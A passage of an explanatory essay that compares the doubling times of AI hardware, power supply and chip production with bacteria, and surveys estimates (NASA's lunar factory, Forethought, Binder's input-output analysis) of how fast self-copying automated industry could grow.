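The 2025 figure is about a third of the power that all human brains use together, at 20 watts each. The IEA's projection implies a doubling time of nearly five years, much longer than OpenAI's. One reason is that ordinary data centers, which store files and run websites, make up a large part of the total and grow more slowly. Another is that newer chips do more computing per watt. Nvidia's B200 does about three times as much as the A100 from four years earlier, an improvement of about 30 percent per year. At that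 rate, if the capacity of new chips grows 2.5 times per year, the power they need grows only about 1.9 times.

If OpenAI kept growing as it did from 2023 to 2025, it would need about 170 gigawatts by the end of 2029, about one and a half times the average power the IEA expects all data centers to use in 2030. So either OpenAI's growth will slow sharply or the IEA's projection is too low. A slowdown is more likely because grid connections and power plants take years to build.

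Photosynthesis supplies nearly all the energy that living things use. Plants, algae and photosynthetic bacteria turn about 105 billion tonnes of carbon per year into new growth, after subtracting what they burn to stay alive. Each gram of carbon in sugar stores about 39 kilojoules:

105 × 10¹⁵ grams × 39,000 joules per gram ≈ 4.1 × 10²¹ joules per year

Photosynthesis captures energy at an average rate of about 130 terawatts, 2,300 times the rate at which the world's data centers used it in 2025. In 2030 the ratio would still be about 1,100. Data centers would need 11 doublings to match photosynthesis, which would take more than 50 years at the growth rate the IEA expects.

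The biosphere captures a large amount of energy because plants build their own collectors. Plants use the sugar their leaves make to grow more leaves, and they have had hundreds of millions of years to cover the land. A data center has to buy its electricity from people who build power plants and lay cables. But people can build where nothing grows and can use gas, uranium or stronger sunlight than plants can, so the energy captured by photosynthesis is a comparison for scale, not an upper limit on the power people can supply.

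### What the doubling times measure

| What doubles | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens* in rich broth | 9.4 minutes |
| *E. coli* in the laboratory | 20 minutes |
| *E. coli* in the wild | About 15 hours |
| Bacteria in rock beneath the ocean floor | 1 to 100 years |
| World capacity to run AI agents | 5.5 months |
| Capacity of the largest single data center | 7 months |
| OpenAI's power capacity, 2023 to 2025 | 7.5 months |
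| AI computing capacity sold each quarter | 9 months |
| Computing per dollar | 1.7 years |
| Electricity use of all data centers, 2025 to 2030 | 4.8 years |

AI chip sales take nine months to double. In that time, *E. coli* could go through almost 20,000 generations in a laboratory, or about 440 in the wild. But wild bacteria die about as fast as they divide, so their numbers hardly change from year to year, while the number of working AI chips has recently been doubling.

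The two kinds of growth also have different causes. For bacteria with plenty of food, the number of new cells depends on how many cells there are to divide:

dN/dt = rN

For AI hardware, the equation is

dC/dt = S − D

The computing capacity in use changes each year by the amount people install minus the amount they retire. Chips do not make chips, so existing capacity does not directly produce new capacity. Annual installations have grown exponentially because investors paid for more factories each year, engineers designed better chips, and workers built and connected more data centers. Revenue from existing AI copies contributes indirectly, by helping persuade investors to pay.

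AI capacity has no characteristic growth rate because its growth depends on people's decisions. The speed of ribosomes limits *E. coli* to roughly the same minimum doubling time in any rich broth. Chip sales, by contrast, grew sixfold in 2023 because companies reacted to ChatGPT, then 2.5-fold per year once factories were at capacity. Extending either sales growth rate far into the future means predicting those decisions.

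If investors stopped paying for expansion but factories kept running at their present rate, capacity would go on rising for years, only no longer exponentially. Suppose that manufacturers sold 12 million H100-equivalents in 2025, which is about right if the total grew 2.5-fold that year. If they sold the same amount every year and each chip lasted six years, the total would level off at

12 million per year × 6 years = 72 million

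That is less than four times the number sold by the end of 2025. While growth is fast, retirements have little effect, since chips more than four years old make up less than 3 percent of a total that grows 2.5-fold per year. Once sales level off, retirements eventually match them and the total stops growing. If production stopped, the number of chips would shrink as they failed, however many copies of the weights people had saved.

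American export controls have already cut off part of the supply to China. Chinese companies were major buyers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2024, and Samsung shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks that December. New controls then blocked most of these sales, and American chip designers soon bought nearly all of the supply. Huawei has to use a separate manufacturing chain, which made about 6 percent of the world's AI chips in 2025. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Stewart.

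Epoch AI estimates that, despite the controls, smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's computing capacity. Smuggling moves chips between countries without increasing the number that TSMC and the memory companies make.

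## Whether machines could build their own hardware

If AI-run industry could mine ore, run factories and lay cables without people, machines would produce new machines as bacteria produce new bacteria. The growth of AI hardware would then depend on how fast machines could copy themselves.

### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to work out seriously how a machine could make another like itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes his simplest version, a machine with an arm and a memory tape that moves through a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up a part, checks the tape to see whether it needs that part, and either throws it back or joins it to the others. When the new body is complete, the machine copies its tape onto the offspring's blank one and switches the offspring on.

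Skeptics had objected that such a machine would need a complete description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever. Von Neumann's design avoids this because the tape needs to describe only the machine's body. The machine first follows the tape as instructions and then copies it, and cells use DNA in the same two ways.

Von Neumann also saw that the difficulty of self-reproduction depends on what counts as a part. Freitas and Gilbreath discuss the example of a robot that can "reproduce" very easily because it only has to insert a fuse into another finished robot. An AI model that copies its weights onto an existing server does much the same thing. A bacterium can start with sugar and salts. Von Neumann's machine falls between these cases because somebody has to supply it with spare parts.

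### A factory that copies itself on the Moon

In 1980, a team at a NASA summer study designed a factory that would land on the Moon as a 100-ton "seed" and make another 100 tons of its own components each year from lunar soil. Robots would melt soil into paving slabs for the floor and dig up more for a chemical plant, which would extract the useful elements. Other machines would cast and cut parts, and assembly robots would put them together under a roof of solar cells.

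Freitas and Zachary (1981) estimated that a full description of the factory would take about 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which is about 7 percent of the size of Kimi K2.6's weights. Storing the description would be easy compared with building the factory.

The share of its own parts and materials that a self-copying system can make for itself is its *closure*. Every part needs tools to make it, and those tools may contain new kinds of part. Suppose the factory starts with 1,000 kinds of part, and each kind requires an average of m new ones:

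total kinds of part = 1,000 × (1 + m + m² + ...) = 1,000 ÷ (1 − m)

The list ends at 2,000 kinds of part if m is 0.5 and at 10,000 if m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the list never ends, so full closure is impossible.

Raw materials impose a similar test. For each element, the factory needs

kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine = element's share of the machine ÷ (its share of the soil × fraction recovered)

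The study assumed that the factory could recover 93 percent of each element. Lunar soil is about 13 percent iron, so a machine that was half iron would need about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine to supply the iron. Copper makes up about 14 parts per million, so if the machine were 1 percent copper, supplying the copper would take about 750 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. If one batch of soil can supply every element, the total needed is the amount for whichever element requires the most soil.

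| Materials in the factory | Number of elements | Soil needed for full closure (kilograms per kilogram of factory) |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as American industry | 84 | 2,984 |
| Average mix of non-fuel materials people use | 28 | 1,631 |
| Simplified lunar design | 18 | 45 |

All three mixes reached more than 90 percent closure with only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil. Freitas and Gilbreath concluded that it might be cheaper to send the last 5 to 10 percent from Earth as "vitamins".

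Freitas and Zachary list microelectronics among the likely vitamins, since chips are light and hard to make. Importing them makes sense for a lunar mine but not for AI, which needs chips more than anything else. If every new factory required a fixed number of imported chips, the chip supply would limit the number of factories, even if each factory made 95 percent of its own mass.

Self-copying is useful because output compounds. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* cites an estimate that a 100-ton lunar plant that could not copy itself would take 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells. Freitas and Zachary calculated that a self-copying one could be producing about a million tons of goods per year after ten years.

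The figure assumes that all the factories work together on each new one, so it starts contributing sooner. This shortens the doubling time from twelve months to about eight. If each factory instead spent a year building its own copy, annual output would reach only about 51,000 tons after ten years, including a year for setup.

These figures illustrate what compounding could do. Freitas and Zachary chose one year as a trial value for the copying time, and 100 tons partly because four Apollo missions could land roughly that much. They did not know how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be. The only industrial system known to produce everything it needs is the world economy, which includes billions of people.

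Some factories already use robots to assemble other robots. The Japanese company FANUC has done this around the clock since 2001 at a plant near Mount Fuji, according to IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025). But assembly is only one step in building hardware, and these factories still need mines, chip makers and power plants to supply them.

### Robots that double every year

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, estimates how fast robots could multiply if AI could control them as well as people control their own bodies. In its account, AI would first direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then replace the workers, and eventually very small machines would take over much of the production.

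With present physical technology, the note puts the doubling time for robots at about a year. The first of its two estimates compares what factories produce with what they are worth:

doubling time = value of a factory's equipment and buildings ÷ value it adds each year

For American manufacturing in 2022, this formula gives about two years. Davidson and Hadshar expect better management by AI to shorten that by a factor of two to four. The formula leaves out the cost of labor, but they assume that running the factories day and night would more than make up for it. The estimate is rough because much of what manufacturers make, such as food, medicine and other consumer goods, can't be used to expand a factory.

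The second estimate is based on how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so one that cost $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. However, today's price spreads the cost of the robot factory over many years of production. If the number of robots doubled every year, each factory would have to recover its cost much sooner. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then reduce it to about a year or less because AI would replace expensive engineers and managers.

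Both estimates are much shorter than the six years in which the world's robots last doubled in number. Forethought calls the note rough and has limited confidence in its methods.

Robots would also get cheaper as factories made more of them. Davidson and Hadshar expect, based on the history of other industries, that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it doubled after every three, and the first doubling in the number of robots took a year, there would be about 260,000 times as many robots after 18 doublings, which would take almost six years. By then, the number of robots would be doubling every six days.

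Davidson and Hadshar made a rough calculation in which robots reach doubling times of less than a day before the Earth runs out of room. At the slow end of their range, each increase in speed takes five doublings of the robot population, so reaching that pace would require the population to grow a billionfold. If it started as a million robots weighing 50 kilograms each, its final mass would be about 100 times the mass of carbon in all living things. Reaching that pace in this case seems possible only if the machines also become much smaller.

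### Why smaller machines copy faster

Small machines can copy themselves faster because a small arm has less distance to travel between parts. Small objects also have more surface for their mass, so they can take in material faster. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, compared 126 species and nine actual or proposed machines and found that copying time rises with the fourth root of mass:

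t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4)

Here t is in seconds and M is in kilograms. A replicator that weighs a ten-thousandth as much should copy itself ten times as fast. The formula gives about 53 minutes for a bacterium of 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms. To copy itself in a week, a replicator would have to weigh about a milligram, roughly as much as a fruit fly. For the 100-ton lunar factory, the formula gives ten years, which is ten times NASA's trial value.

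Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate the fastest possible doubling time for robots. Some bacteria double within hours, but they may be too simple to build complex machines. In good conditions, fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Both have brains, so Davidson and Hadshar consider days or weeks a plausible minimum for robots.

Flies and rats are imperfect examples because they eat food that other organisms have made. In von Neumann's terms, they live in a sea of ready-made parts. A machine that had to start from rock would have more work to do.

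A reader of Binder's series, discussed below, applied the same idea to a machine shop that makes its own equipment. He estimated that most industrial processes run five times as fast if everything is five times smaller. Combined with continuous operation and shorter-lived equipment, this cut his estimated doubling time from about a year to about five weeks. He noted that ovens and electric motors do not follow this rule. Chip making may be an even bigger exception, because drawing smaller features has required larger machines.

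Slow copying also creates a financial problem. Freitas and Merkle point out that a millionfold expansion requires 20 doublings, which might take 2 to 20 years with full-sized machinery. Investors would have to wait that long for a factory that could be obsolete when finished. This problem applies especially to AI chips, whose designs improve every year or two.

### A growth rate from industrial statistics

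Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series by a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), replaces the rough estimates with detailed records of American industry. The US government publishes *input-output tables*, which list what each industry buys from every other. The aluminum industry's entries, for example, include the electricity, ore and machining it uses. Other tables record how much equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out.

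The calculation assumes that machines do all the work and that nobody consumes any of the output. All output then goes to one of three uses:

output = materials used up + replacement of worn-out equipment + new equipment

Suppose an industry with $100 of equipment makes $120 of machinery a year. It uses up $50 of that as materials and needs $10 to replace what wears out. The remaining $60 is new equipment, so the industry grows at a rate of 0.6 per year. Dividing the natural log of 2, about 0.69, by the growth rate gives a doubling time of about 14 months.

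A real economy has many products, and it needs them in the right proportions. With 398 industries, the same balance is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

The list x gives each industry's output. For each unit of output, table A gives the materials required, D the yearly replacements and B the equipment. The highest growth rate g that all the industries can sustain together is called the *Von Neumann growth rate*, because von Neumann worked out how to calculate it.

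With free labor and factories running as they did in 2017, the rate is 0.61 per year. The table gives doubling times for an economy whose factories are staffed around the clock, first with realistic maintenance stops and then with none. Each row includes the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Added assumption | Growth rate with normal stops (per year) | Doubling time (months) | Growth rate with no stops (per year) | Doubling time (months) |
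|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.85 | 10 | 1.38 | 6 |
| Robots and computers do the work, at a cost | 0.79 | 11 | 1.26 | 7 |
| Mining and fuel need twice the equipment | 0.70 | 12 | 1.20 | 7 |
| Construction and delivery take time | 0.59 | 14 | 0.95 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 | 0.57 | 15 |

The capacity of AI chips sold each quarter already doubles every nine months, so a self-copying industry might not expand AI hardware any faster than today. AI companies can grow this fast because they buy from a much larger economy, which they cannot outgrow for long. A self-copying industry could keep up its pace much longer because the mines, power plants and factories would grow along with the chips.

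The transition would take several years because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery to grow at the maximum rate. In the fastest-growing version of the economy, machinery makes up 17 percent of output, compared with 1 percent today. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again.

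The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes the transition as an automated sector that grows inside the existing economy. If K is its stock of equipment and I is what the rest of the economy invests in it each year, then

dK/dt = gK + I

Nearly all growth in AI hardware now comes from I, the investment that people choose to make. The other term, gK, is the growth rate multiplied by the value of the equipment the sector already owns, and it has the same form as the equation for bacteria with plenty of food. At a growth rate of 0.6 per year, gK becomes the larger term once the sector owns equipment worth about 20 months of outside investment. After that, the automated sector would depend less and less on human investors.

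In the third part, Binder considers how much faster the economy could grow if it stopped using production methods designed around human workers. Automated factories would not need offices or payroll departments. They could also use cheaper machines that wore out sooner, since in an economy that doubled every year, a machine built to last 30 years would be a negligible part of the total for most of its life. Some methods from 1947 would become attractive again because they use more labor and less equipment. Binder estimates that these changes would raise the maximum growth rate to between 1 and 2 per year, a doubling time of four to eight months.

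Construction delays limit the benefit of better machines. If new equipment takes L years to enter service and produces k times its own value per year, the growth rate is

g = k × e^(−gL)

If machines take a year to build and each produces twice its own value per year, their growth rate is 0.85 per year. Making them ten times as productive raises the rate only to 2.2. At that point, building machines faster would help more than further increasing their productivity.

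### A solar grid that doubles in weeks

Binder next asked which industries most limit growth. For this he used *payback time*, the time an industry's equipment takes to produce enough of the industry's own product to replace itself. This includes the product that suppliers use, such as the electricity that goes into the steel for a power plant. The industry cannot grow faster than

maximum growth rate = 1 ÷ payback time

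| Industry | Payback time, present economy (days) | Payback time, solar-powered economy (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 30 | 570 |
| Oil and gas | 41 | 4 |
| Machine tools | 29 | 29 |
| Iron and steel | 18 | 19 |
| Computing | 10 | 10 |

These times are short because each counts only one product. A steel mill can produce the steel for another mill in 18 days, but the new mill also needs machinery, electricity and a building. When Binder combined all the industries, with robots doing the work and no offices or other facilities for people, the maximum growth rate was 1.15 per year, a doubling time of about seven months. In an economy powered by solar panels, the maximum was 0.48 per year, or about 17 months, because current solar farms take so long to return the energy used to build them.

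Much of a solar panel's material is there to make it last for decades. Binder designed one to last a single year, with help from the AI model Claude. It is a thin plastic film that robots would unroll on the ground and staple down, with light-absorbing layers about a thousandth of a millimeter thick in total. Each square meter weighs about 100 grams, takes 4.1 million joules to make, and produces 40 watts on average:

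4.1 million joules ÷ 40 watts ≈ 100,000 seconds

The film would therefore take a little over a day to produce as much energy as was used to make it. Cables, converters and batteries lengthen this time, especially if the power has to travel far. Factories also take energy to build and time to start working. For example, an aluminum smelting cell has to run for 16 days before the energy used to make its metal equals the energy used to make the cell.

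| Design | Energy payback time (days) | Shortest doubling time with factories and delays (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, daytime only | 1.7 | 9 |
| Power used on site, with batteries | 4.3 | 10 |
| Power sent 1,000 kilometers, daytime only | 12 | 23 |
| Power sent 1,000 kilometers, with batteries | 10 | 16 |

These are limits on how fast the power supply could grow, not forecasts for the whole economy. They assume abundant robot labor, no long shipping delays, and parts that nobody yet makes at scale. One battery catalyst has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests but would need to last a year. The solar panels' light-absorbing layers would also use up known cesium reserves at around 100 terawatts, though other designs might avoid this. A doubling time of weeks is still a reasonable estimate for the energy supply alone, because the solar grid could double in about a month with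 today's factory equipment, before counting delays.

Algae show that solar-powered machinery can copy itself even faster. In good conditions, the fastest-growing kinds double in number every couple of hours, and they build their own light collectors from water, dissolved minerals and carbon dioxide. That makes them a better precedent than fruit flies, which eat what other organisms have built.

But Binder notes that algae cannot generate electricity, hold a stable large structure or send energy over long distances. Each cell uses the energy it collects on the spot, so algae need none of the wires, towers and batteries that account for most of the energy the long-distance solar grid requires. Binder thinks that very small machines might also avoid this energy use if they did all their work locally, which might make a doubling time of several days possible.

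Algae sustain their fastest growth only while they are sparse. Once they cover the surface of a pond, they shade one another, and the sunlit area limits further growth. A solar-powered industry would have the same problem when it ran out of suitable land.

### Whether chips would hold everything up

The ten-day payback time is for computing, which data centers sell to other industries. It means that in ten days a data center can do all the computing needed to build another one. It does not measure how long a chip factory takes to make the equipment for a second chip factory, so it does not show that AI could copy its own hardware almost at once.

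Binder accepts that chips, robots and vehicles might limit growth more than energy does. They need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing than solar panels or steel, so it is harder to calculate from basic physics how fast their production could grow.

Readers of the first part raised the same doubt, and one suggested that the main obstacle might be doubling production of the most advanced chips every year with current technology. Binder replied that chips are only a small share of the equipment the economy needs, and that a larger chip industry could make up for long delays. He added that he had not investigated this in detail and that the problem might be hidden inside a larger sector.

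*The AI Industrial Explosion* may underestimate how much equipment chip factories need. American statistics list equipment for only about 70 broad industries, so the paper gives each detailed industry the average for its group. It therefore treats a chip factory as needing no more equipment per dollar of output than other electronics plants. The statistics also describe American industry, while most of the supply chain for advanced AI chips is abroad.

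Cost alone probably would not stop growth. When Binder assumed that robots and computing were ten times as expensive, the doubling time with normal stops rose only from about 11 to 18 months. But money cannot immediately replace a missing machine or a skill that only one company has. Nobody has shown that robots could build a chip factory, or the machines inside it, without human help.

A self-copying industry could start with older types of chips, which are easier to make. It would need more chips and more electricity to run the same AI models.

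### Other objections

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that "weak links" would restrain explosive growth. When production requires many different tasks, the ones that improve slowest limit total output, however fast the rest improve. Binder answers that if machines did 19 tasks out of 20, the workers they replaced could move to the last one, and output could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. At 14 months per doubling, that growth would take about five years. This answer works for tasks that many people can learn, but less well for tasks that need years of training, such as adjusting a lithography machine.

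Other economists doubt that growth can accelerate, because new ideas are getting harder to find. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* calls the fall in research productivity a serious problem for forecasts that rely on automated research. This objection barely affects Binder's calculation, which assumes no new inventions beyond those needed to automate the work. It matters more for Davidson and Hadshar, who expect improving technology to shorten the doubling time from a year to days.

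A lack of customers could also slow growth. One reader asked who would buy a new car every other day. Others replied that governments could keep ordering weapons in an arms race, or that the owners of the machines could pursue huge projects of their own. Binder thinks ordinary demand would last for some time, because giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output.

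Governments could forbid self-copying factories or limit how fast they spread. Binder expects regulation to slow them but not stop them, because any country that allowed them would soon become much richer than its rivals. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Grilo (2026) accepts that Binder has shown that such growth is possible but thinks the calculations provide very little evidence about how likely it is.
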